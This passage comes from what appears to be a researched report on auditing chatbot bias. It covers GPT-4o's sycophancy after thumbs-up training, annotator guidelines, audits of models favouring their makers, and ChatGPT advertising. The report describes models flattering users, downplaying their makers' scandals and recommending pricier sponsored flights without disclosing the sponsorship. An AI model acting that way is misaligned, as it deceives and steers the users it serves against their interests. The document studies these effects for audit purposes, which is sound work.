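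It isn't entirely clear how new OpenAI's use of such signals was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the update to be the first with an extra reward based on thumbs, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI's first post describes user signals such as thumbs as a regular part of teaching its models. Both accounts could be true if thumbs had previously played a smaller or less direct role, but only training records could confirm that. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had also relied heavily for GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT asked users to make these choices millions of times a day, a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily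 on the choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

Court cases have not yet supplied the missing information. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI, and sycophancy is central to their case. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* stresses that their claims are allegations for a trial to examine. A trial could make internal documents public, but the complaint does not prove how OpenAI trained the model or why.

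Users and OpenAI agree that the model flattered people. OpenAI is the only source for the link to preference training, and it hedges, saying that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift and that each change "may have played a part". No evidence suggests that anyone wanted a sycophantic model. To test the link independently, an auditor would need to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions. One comparison might not be enough, because the changes may have caused the shift in combination. OpenAI had tested them separately, and each had looked beneficial by itself. It names three of them (user feedback, memory and fresher data), and testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the model.

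### Why a published specification is not the annotators' rulebook

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. An auditor can use these documents as a standard to hold each company to, but they don't show what annotators saw on their screens.

GPT-4o shows most clearly that a company's published guidelines can differ from what its training rewards. OpenAI points out in its second post that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy throughout. But OpenAI weighed several considerations when choosing reward signals, including agreement with the Spec and whether users liked the answer. An auditor who read only the Spec would have concluded that OpenAI trained against flattery, and would have misjudged what the update rewarded.

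If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the Surge list shows that a vendor can add working rules the developer has never seen. The developer's documents could not disclose such rules. Guidelines also have to settle matters too small for a public statement of principles, such as which of two dull but correct answers raters should prefer. An interested party could introduce a lot of bias through these small decisions without contradicting the published text.

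The labelling instructions for InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022, came closer to a real rulebook because OpenAI had written them for annotators. They are no longer current, and they were incomplete. Steve Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, quotes their instruction to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). He objects that an annotator can't tell from it whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or the standards of the community. OpenAI's researchers filled such gaps by answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened job applicants by how often their labels agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75%. The effective rules therefore included the chat messages and the researchers' labels, and an auditor would need both.

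Anthropic's early work gave crowdworkers even less guidance. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, although Coyne notes that the researchers too kept a channel for discussing hard cases.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the constitution is closer to the working rules, but Coyne observes that the language model used as the judge also draws on its pretraining to interpret each principle. An auditor would want the exact prompts that give the model these principles, and the guidelines for any human annotators whose labels are used in the same training.

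### Testing a single clause

An auditor who does obtain the guidelines can find out whether a suspicious clause changes the labels. The first step is to code every clause by whose interest it serves. At least two people should do this separately, without knowing which company wrote the text, and then measure how often they agree. The reports on Omni and the Surge list give enough detail to try it:

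| Reported content | Who plausibly benefits |
|---|---|
| Omni: messages should be friendly and relevant | The user and Meta |
| Omni: avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user raised them | The user, and Meta's reputation |
| Omni: send one follow-up, after at least five messages in 14 days | The user |
| Omni: improve re-engagement and retention | Meta |
| Surge: draw on approved sites such as the Mayo Clinic | The user |
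| Surge: avoid sites such as Reddit and the New York Times | Unclear, the developer if the reason was licensing |

Most of these entries look harmless, and the only one that plainly serves Meta states an aim without telling annotators what to prefer. Coders who judge each clause separately might therefore pass the Omni guidelines, even though the project existed partly to bring people back, so they should also code the task itself. Even then, they could not classify the barred sites without knowing why Surge barred them.

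The second step is an experiment on a clause in the guidelines, for example a hypothetical one that tells annotators to prefer answers about office software that mention the developer's own product. The auditor collects pairs of answers of about equal quality, in which only one answer names the product. Annotators are randomly split into two groups that label the same pairs, one with the full guidelines and the other with the same guidelines minus the clause. Each annotator should see only one version, because someone who has read the clause can't forget it. A third group could get a neutral clause of the same length instead, in case any extra instruction changes how carefully people read.

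If an answer that names the product wins 50% of comparisons without the clause and 60% with it, the clause adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, to that answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, with β = 1, a chatbot that named the product in 20% of its answers before training would name it in about 27% afterwards.

The experiment needn't be large. The auditor needs about 385 independent judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 55% takes about 1,560 per group. Judgements by one person are not fully independent, so in practice both figures should be higher.

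Nobody appears to have run this test on a leaked commercial guideline. Coyne notes that survey researchers have long known that small changes in a question's wording can alter the answers, but he lists the effect of instructions on annotators as something that still needs study. A test on hired volunteers would probably understate the effect at a vendor, where people who can lose their work for disagreeing with the client's own labels have a strong reason to follow every clause, even one they think is silly. A clear instruction to prefer one product also makes annotators agree with one another more, so the clause would improve results on the usual quality checks.

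A positive result would show that the clause can change labels. To learn whether the changed labels would alter a model, the auditor could train two small reward models, one on each set of labels, and compare their scores on new pairs. This would not show whether the developer's chatbot changed, because the developer might have discarded the batch, outweighed it with other signals or corrected it later. The auditor would also need a record that connects the labels with the released model.

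### When a commercial clause is a legitimate choice

A company may reasonably tell annotators what kind of product it wants to make, so a clause that serves its interest isn't improper for that reason alone. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps in judging when such a clause is improper. Under the extension model, they stand in for the designers and apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time for. Under the evidence model, they supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community believes or wants. Under the authority model, they have a right to decide, as a representative group of the public, even where no answer is correct.

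Coyne favours extension for matters of style, because companies have something like property rights in how their chatbots talk. On this view, a company could acceptably ask annotators to prefer cheerful answers because cheerful chatbots sell better. He favours evidence for factual accuracy, since designers usually have no better access to the facts than well-chosen annotators do. If a company told annotators to rate its own spreadsheet program as the most reliable, it would corrupt that evidence, because the labels would reflect the company's wishes but be presented as findings about the software.

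Product recommendations fall between the two. Coyne says that property rights favour extension for "style and helpfulness", and a company could argue that naming its own product is its idea of help. But he also grants that helpfulness has several parts, including correctness. It is better to divide recommendations the way he proposes to divide annotation generally. The company can decide how warmly the chatbot describes a shoe, but not what counts as a correct answer about whether the shoe costs less than $100 or suits a runner with wide feet.

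What the company tells the public matters too. Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer controls its labels but presents them as independent judgement, and warns that this can shift responsibility for harm away from the people who made the decisions. A shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's products misleads hardly anyone. But a clause favouring the maker's products would be deceptive in a general assistant whose maker describes its answers as what impartial people found most helpful, even if every recommendation were defensible.

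By this standard, Meta could decide how its film-enthusiast chatbot talks, but whether a particular person wants to hear from it again depends on that person. Annotators should therefore judge whether the user would welcome the message, which the reported criteria do not require. For the Surge list, reliability is a factual reason to approve a medical site. Avoiding legal risk may be a good reason to bar a newspaper, but it serves the company's interests, and users who rely on the answers have an interest in knowing about it.

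Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are harder to classify because they are evidence of what users liked at that moment, but OpenAI used them to teach its models how to apply principles its staff had written. Coyne calls a training process self-defeating when its parts follow conflicting standards, and leaves open whether this could explain some sycophancy. GPT-4o's sycophancy looks like a good candidate for this explanation, since the model's designers stated principles that opposed flattery, but users sometimes rewarded it with their ratings.

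## Testing whether chatbots favour the companies that made them

An auditor who can't get a company's guidelines or reward signals can still test whether its chatbot's answers favour the company. Bad news about the developer makes a good test because a gentle answer benefits the company but usually not the user. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran such an output audit on 21 models from seven companies, using 206 negative news stories and 25 prompt templates. They preregistered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers. Otherwise, with so many models and prompts, an auditor could try several analyses and report whichever made a company look worst.

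### Choosing the stories and scoring the answers

The stories came mainly from two years of New York Times articles and popular links on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A keyword search narrowed these to about 5,650 items. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated each item for its relevance to an AI company, the damage it could do to that company's reputation and how controversial it was. It also grouped items about the same event. Finke and Casper kept up to 50 of the highest-rated stories per company, 193 in all. Four experts on AI policy and journalism suggested events that the search had missed, which added 17 stories. The researchers added 15 more by hand about DeepSeek and Alibaba, for which the search had found only 12. They dropped 19 stories whose full text they could not get.

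Each template puts a story into a question that a user might ask. In some, the user asks for a summary, or whether the author is fair. In others, the user asks whether to cancel a subscription, or whether an employee should leave the company. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how flattering its language was, what position it took and whether it left out damaging information. The average of these three scores is the answer's favourability score. The judge models came from all seven companies, and the researchers did not tell them which model had written an answer.

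The audit depends on comparing scores, because a single score is weak evidence of bias. An answer that advises against a boycott gets a 5 for its position, even when the customer in the story waited a month for help with a bill and a boycott would be an overreaction.

### Why a raw comparison would mislead

Suppose two companies, A and B, have these average scores, which are invented:

| | Stories about A | Stories about B |
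|---|---|---|
| A's models | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B's models | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A's models treat A's scandals a full point more kindly than B's scandals, which looks like loyalty. But they are also half a point harsher on A than B's models are, which looks like the opposite. Both impressions are wrong. A's scandals are milder, so everyone's models score them a point higher, and B's models are half a point kinder about everything. The right comparison subtracts one row's gap from the other's:

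(3.0 − 2.0) − (3.5 − 2.5) = 0

If A's models instead scored 3.6 on A's stories, the result would be 0.6 points, a real sign of partiality. But an auditor who tested only these two companies' models couldn't tell whether A's models favoured A or B's models favoured B, because either would produce the same four scores. The auditor can find out by also testing models from companies with no stake in A or B.

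Finke and Casper apply the same idea to seven companies with a linear model:

Y = μ + α(model) + β(story) + γ(judge) + ν(template) + θ · χ + ε

Y is an answer's score and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for how favourable the model's answers are in general, how mild the story is, how lenient the judge is and how much the prompt encourages favourable answers. χ is +1/2 if the story is about the model's own company and −1/2 if it isn't. θ, the partiality estimate, is therefore how much more favourably a company's models describe its own controversies after these adjustments. ε is the unexplained remainder.

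The researchers scaled θ so that 1 means the most favourable possible answers about the model's own company and the least favourable about all others. A gap of 0.6 points, out of a possible 4, gives a θ of 0.15. To see how easily chance could produce a given θ, they shuffled the unexplained differences among comparable answers a million times and recalculated θ each time. They also corrected for running seven tests.

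### What the audit found

| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, with corrected p-values below 0.00001, but the effects are not large. OpenAI's is about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, which no user would notice in a conversation. For Alibaba, Meta and Google, the intervals end below OpenAI's central estimate, which is evidence that any partiality is smaller than that estimate.

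Models from the same company sometimes differed widely. DeepSeek V3.2 had a θ of 0.133, compared with 0.065 for R1 and 0.048 for V4 Pro, so DeepSeek's overall figure depends more on the choice of models than Finke and Casper suggest. They also point out that, at each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This may be a real trend, but at xAI and OpenAI the newest model nearly tied with an older one.

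### How far to trust the estimates

Google's Gemini screened the stories, and the test found no favouritism by Google's models, so there is some reason to suspect the screening. If Gemini had rated all of Google's scandals too mildly, little would have changed, because the researchers took the top stories for each company separately and the formula accounts for milder ones. It would be worse if Gemini had left out the stories on which Google's models are most defensive. The experts' suggestions offer some protection against this, but selecting the stories again with another company's model would be a better check.

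Finke and Casper tested the judges by estimating θ for the model that scored the answer instead of the one that wrote it. The estimates ranged from −0.005 to 0.016, and every interval included zero. They take this as strong evidence that using models in place of human annotators did not distort the findings. I think this evidence covers only one kind of distortion, because the test can't show whether people would agree with the judges about which answers sound favourable.

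Six of the 25 templates tell the model to commit to one answer or not to hedge. The formula accounts for templates that produce more favourable answers in general, but not for ones that magnify partiality. Forcing a yes or no could turn a slight lean into a large difference in score. Re-estimating θ without those six templates would show how much they affect the estimate. The four most striking answers that Finke and Casper print, which they chose for being extreme, all come from such prompts.

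Models may also respond sceptically to news from after their training ended. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models raised the possibility of a fabricated story in 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of answers about other companies. Allowing for each model's training cutoff barely changed the estimates, with Anthropic's falling from 0.047 to 0.045. Unfamiliar news is therefore not the main explanation, and selective doubt may be one way the partiality works.

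*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' answers to questions that differed only in the company named. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini's answers were slightly less favourable to Google.

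In another test, a user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asks for relevant research. In 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their work. The paper is reasonable to cite, so a single answer citing it would not reveal a bias. The model mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer, but in only 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. The other models hardly ever mentioned one.

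The two studies agree about Anthropic and Google but not about OpenAI. *Corporate Loyalty* estimated an effect for OpenAI small enough that a handful of tests could miss it. Betley and colleagues also warn that comparisons with other companies' models are unfair to Claude, because they developed most of their tests on it.

A company's models could also discuss its scandals impartially and still favour its products. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of code written by language models, was prompted by a real case in which Gemini replaced the service a user had specified with one of Google's. This is a single case, but it involves a company for which Finke and Casper found no partiality.

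### Four explanations and the evidence each would leave

Finke and Casper's experiment does not show why some models are partial. They suggest that the developer might have intended it, that it might be a side effect of how the developer trained the model, or that the model might have formed a goal of protecting its maker. A simpler version of the last idea is that models favour whatever they associate with themselves. The partiality might also come from pretraining text. An auditor with inside access could look for different evidence of each explanation, including in checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at successive stages of training.

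| Explanation | Annotation guidelines | Preference data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's intention | An instruction to protect the company | Gentle answers beat candid ones more often when the story is about the developer | A jump after training on those comparisons |
| Side effect of training | No such instruction, perhaps broad language about the company's mission | Possibly the same tilt, from annotators or AI judges who favour the company | A jump after whichever stage used the slanted material |
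| Pretraining text | Nothing relevant | No tilt needed | Bias already present before any tuning |
| Self-preference | Nothing relevant | No tilt needed | Bias appears once the model can identify itself, and changes if it gets another name |

There is little public evidence that companies intentionally make their chatbots favour them. Finke and Casper cite a passage in Claude's constitution about avoiding reputational harm to Anthropic. But the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and the same document instructs Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. xAI's head of engineering acknowledged in 2025 that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to block sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This shows that someone at the company was willing to interfere, but a system prompt is not preference training, and one written for the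 public chatbot would not normally reach models tested through an API, the connection that programmers use.

A side effect of training seems a more plausible explanation in Claude's case. Betley and colleagues suggest that Claude's constitution, which discusses Anthropic's mission and commercial success, could give it a general sympathy for the company, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec rules out pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a separate aim. This fits their own results but doesn't explain the larger estimates for xAI and DeepSeek.

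AI judges could produce the same side effect through preference data. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to pick the best of four answers to mathematical problems. One model had written all four, and the researchers attached the names of different models at random. Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. An unbiased judge would choose each in 25%. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two datasets. When the researchers told both agents to load only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared. A developer that used its own model as a judge could build such a bias into its preference data without writing any instruction to do so. An auditor should therefore check whether the judge could see which model each answer was attributed to.

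### Does the bias follow the maker or the name?

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match names with good and bad words. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o overwhelmingly paired the good words with its own name and the bad ones with its rivals' names. The preference vanished through the API, apparently because no system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT. Adding one line that did so restored the preference.

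The researchers then gave the models false names. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini to GPT and Google to OpenAI. They also invented a model called Kingo and a maker called Ramp AI, and models that they named Kingo preferred Ramp AI. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to favour OpenAI, the preference would not have changed with the model's name, and pretraining text can't have praised a company that doesn't exist. Pretraining may still have played some part, because the models' preferences among chief executives partly followed how well known each one was.

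The names also affected advice, though much less. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a security product at 5.74 out of 7 if the product ran on GPT and 5.62 if the product ran on Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 5.60 and the Gemini version at 5.88.

This makes the results of *Corporate Loyalty* harder to interpret, because the prompts that Finke and Casper published do not tell the models their names. Some models could identify themselves anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made them and advised the user to be sceptical. If GPT-4o could not identify itself, self-preference should have given it a θ of about zero, but its estimate was 0.032, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.051. Something else probably contributed, unless the two studies used versions that differ in whether they can identify themselves.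 Public chatbots, including Google's, could also be more partial than the API results suggest, because their system prompts usually name the model.

An auditor could test this without inside access by running the *Corporate Loyalty* prompts three times, once with the model's true name, once with a rival's name and once with no name. If the favouritism followed the name, self-preference would be the best explanation. If the models kept favouring their real maker under a rival's name, the bias would more likely come from something they had learned about that company, though the test could not show when they learned it.

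### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints can reveal when a bias appeared, as research on other biases has shown. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined OLMo 3, a family of open models whose makers released checkpoints from each stage of training. In the chat version, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and jumped when DPO training on preference pairs began. In a version built for step-by-step reasoning, which went through the same stages, the preference stayed close to its pretrained level. That version's preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the chat version's pairs compared chat answers. The jump therefore seems to have come from the content of the comparisons rather than from DPO itself.

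A bias can start before preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning set most of a model's stances on political topics, and that training on a common preference dataset then changed them little. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a smaller OLMo model's overall bias measured 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning, but one part of that bias stayed near its pretrained level throughout. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that pretrained differences between two model families were still clear after more than 630,000 preference comparisons.

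In a single series of checkpoints, each stage starts from what the previous one produced, so a jump after DPO might depend on something the model learned earlier. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths, which leave out stages or reverse their order. This is feasible for small research models, but probably only the developer could afford to do it for a large commercial chatbot.

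The method needs some adapting to test for self-favouring, because a pretrained model does not answer questions reliably. An auditor might instead measure the probability it gives to a prepared candid answer and a prepared gentle one, swapping the company names between tests. The auditor should also repeat the test with false names at every later checkpoint. Tuning often teaches a model who made it, so a jump in favouritism at that stage could come from slanted labels or from self-preference.

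DeepSeek is the most promising subject for outsiders because it publishes its models' weights and its estimated bias was clearly positive, although the test also needs the pretrained version. For Grok, Claude and the main GPT models, the developers would have to supply the checkpoints. If the bias appeared only after preference training and still favoured the real maker under every name, that would be good evidence that the preference data caused it, though not that anyone intended it.

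## Advertising in ChatGPT and the claim that it leaves answers unaffected

A chatbot that treats its own maker fairly could still favour companies that pay the maker. OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026 and says that the advertisements do not affect the answers. Several experiments have found that chatbots are easily swayed by an advertisement or a commercial instruction in their prompt. But OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from the model that answers, and those experiments can't test that claim.

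### The launch and what changed afterwards

OpenAI set out its advertising principles on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. Adults see ads on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, but not on more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), labelled ads appear below the answer, and the company matches them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. OpenAI does not show ads to people it believes are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

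By mid-August ads had reached eight more countries, and OpenAI then announced an expansion to 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). At the end of the month, it reported tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

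OpenAI's incentives changed as well. In February it said it would put the most relevant ad first, but according to its current help page, it also considers advertisers' bids. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase, so OpenAI's income depends more on what people do after reading an answer. The company also plans to let businesses reach users in "more native ways", which could make ads harder to distinguish from answers.

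Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how a separate language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, chooses the ads. The orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for things the user might buy. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a brand's new shoes, it may search for shoes that suit a hiking trip. The system retrieves matching ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction that picks the winner and sets the price. Sometimes it returns no ad. Advertisers get totals for views, clicks and purchases but never see the conversations or the queries, so they also couldn't check OpenAI's claim that ads don't affect the answers.

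Anthropic chose not to carry ads and mocked the idea in a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." According to Digitalis, a consultancy, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the campaign "dishonest" and said that OpenAI would never put ads into answers the way the campaign showed. Refusing ads helped Anthropic's business, at least briefly. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* cites estimates that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. A chatbot without ads has no advertisers to please, but its maker may still have partners and products of its own to favor.

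### Three claims in one

OpenAI's wording has hardly changed since January: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Altman promised that it would not "accept money" to influence them, The Hacker News (2026) reported. His promise addressed a concern from December 2025, when, according to PPC Land, reports suggested that OpenAI's models might give priority to sponsored content. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* has the fullest version, adding that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers "have no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses".

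An auditor can't test a sentence as broad as "ads do not influence answers" in one go. It contains at least three narrower claims:

1. No text from advertisers reaches the model while it writes an answer.
2. No data about ad clicks or ad revenue enters the model's training.
3. No guideline tells annotators or AI judges to reward answers that suit sponsors.

OpenAI's account of separate systems mainly supports the first claim. EconoTimes reports that a delay or outage in the advertising service does not hold up a reply, so the model apparently doesn't wait for an ad before it writes. An ad could still be part of the conversation when the user asks the next question, but OpenAI says ChatGPT can't see ads by default. The one exception is when a user presses "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shares it with the model. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to earlier chats, the model can draw on that conversation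 later.

Outsiders can test this first claim, because anyone can become an advertiser. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* reports that the news site 404 Media bought two ads to examine the system. An auditor could buy an ad containing an invented phrase that appears nowhere else, not even on the page the ad links to, and look for the phrase in the answers that follow. Finding it would refute the claim, but its absence would be weaker evidence, since an ad can influence a model's answer without the model repeating its words.

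Outsiders can't test the second claim directly. Systems that are separate while ChatGPT answers could still exchange data later, when OpenAI prepares the next round of training. The assurance that advertisers can't alter responses doesn't cover what OpenAI itself does with ad clicks. The broader promise, read literally, would forbid training on them. The help page says that clicking or hiding an ad doesn't add anything to a user's ChatGPT memory, but it doesn't mention training. To check this, an auditor would need a list of the data used for each reward signal.

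Advertising might affect preference data even if OpenAI never trains on ad clicks. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and a person who rates an answer with an ad underneath may partly be rating the ad. This is a milder version of the problem Wu and Bao described, in which users rate answers that contain sponsored text. OpenAI could check for it by comparing the ratings of similar answers with and without an ad, or leave out ratings from conversations that had ads.

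The third claim depends on guidelines that OpenAI does not publish. The Insider also reports, citing 404 Media, that OpenAI's contractors employ hundreds of people to read real ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Lily. An auditor would want to see the instructions these people receive and to know whether they see the ads.

OpenAI also states as a principle that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That would still allow it to optimise for return visits, which the New York Times reported as one of ChatGPT's key measures in 2025, and each return is another chance to show an ad.

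OpenAI cites its own measurements as evidence that the programme works as promised. In March it reported no effect on consumer trust metrics and said users dismissed few ads, and in August it said its measures of trust had remained strong. In its announcements from January to August, OpenAI neither named an outsider who had checked the answers nor offered to let one do so. The third-party measurement it does offer is for advertisers and covers how well their campaigns sell. Trust is also a poor measure of whether answers are independent of advertising, because users who don't notice a bias have no reason to lose trust.

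The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, a status that brings independent audits and could therefore provide an outside check on the claim that ads leave answers unaffected. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an early academic study of the live programme, instead examines who sees the ads.

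### What chatbots do when told to sell

There is good evidence of what would follow if the first claim were false and advertisers' interests did reach the model with the user's question. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, without insisting, that the assistant give priority to airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the assistant had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

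The models also took account of who was asking. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. To find out what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues then stated the user's wealth and the commission, and fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β · (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ · r · c₁

Here c₀ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₁ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β measures how strongly the extra cost to the user affects its recommendation, and γ how strongly the company's commission does. Most models had a high α and responded to the user's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This suggests that the models were mostly following the instruction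 and that the amount of money at stake had little effect. Wu and colleagues caution that some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest did not reliably stop them from recommending the sponsored flight. Most recommended it less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it in more than 90% of trials. In another experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials and did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the alternative less often but almost never disclosed that it was sponsored. The researchers detected no false statements about prices or flight times, so these answers would have passed a fact-check.

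*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a partial replication on twelve models, found the same gap between richer and poorer users. It also reports that a short request for a table prevents the sponsored recommendations. Shoppers can use this technique, but an audit whose prompts all ask for tables could miss a bias that ordinary users encounter.

### What the selling does to people

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on people's choices. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

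| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

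The accuracy score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. People chose sponsored books less often when they saw labels and a warning, but the difference was less than six points and could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the second and third rows matters most for ChatGPT. Putting sponsored books first barely changed what people chose, but a chatbot that argued for them more than doubled how often people chose them. An ad below the answer may therefore do little harm compared with one that becomes part of the answer. The low accuracy scores are also the reason to discount OpenAI's trust metrics, because only 22% of people noticed any bias even when the chatbot was pushing certain books.

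It is less clear that the persuasion left people worse off. Afterwards they could keep the book or take a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Most people stood by their choice when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, though the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about one in the search group. But the books were real and presumably readable, so steering someone from one to another does less harm than steering them to a flight at twice the price.

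A model's choice of product may matter more in medicine. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study in The Lancet Digital Health led by Mahmud Omar of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. The researchers gave 12 models descriptions of patients in 33 scenarios, either alone or directly after a clearly labelled advertisement for a real drug, and collected over 258,000 responses. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. In four cases a model went from never choosing the drug to choosing it every time. Only about 30% of the written answers the researchers checked mentioned the ad as a reason.

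The ads shifted the models' choices among reasonable options but did not make them recommend treatments that lacked evidence. Omar points out that this influence is easy to miss because each answer still looks medically sound. The set-up closely resembles someone pressing "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad and then asking for advice, although OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health.

All three experiments put the commercial influence into the prompt, so they measure how susceptible the models are to it. They can't show that training instilled a preference for any company. The first two were designed to cancel out such preferences. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so an airline the model already favored would be the sponsor in some trials and the rival in others. Salvi and colleagues did the same with books. The drug study compared answers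 to the same case with and without an ad. Any trained preference for a drug would be included in the 35%, where it can't be separated from the medical reasons for choosing that drug.

### What consumers see and what programmers see

An audit of trained or hidden influence in ChatGPT has to leave the prompt unchanged and study the service that people use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) did this for product advice in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They submitted 117 questions that real users had asked chatbots, three times each, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and obtained 1,536 responses. For ChatGPT and Gemini, they sent each question to the public website and the API within a fraction of a second of each other.

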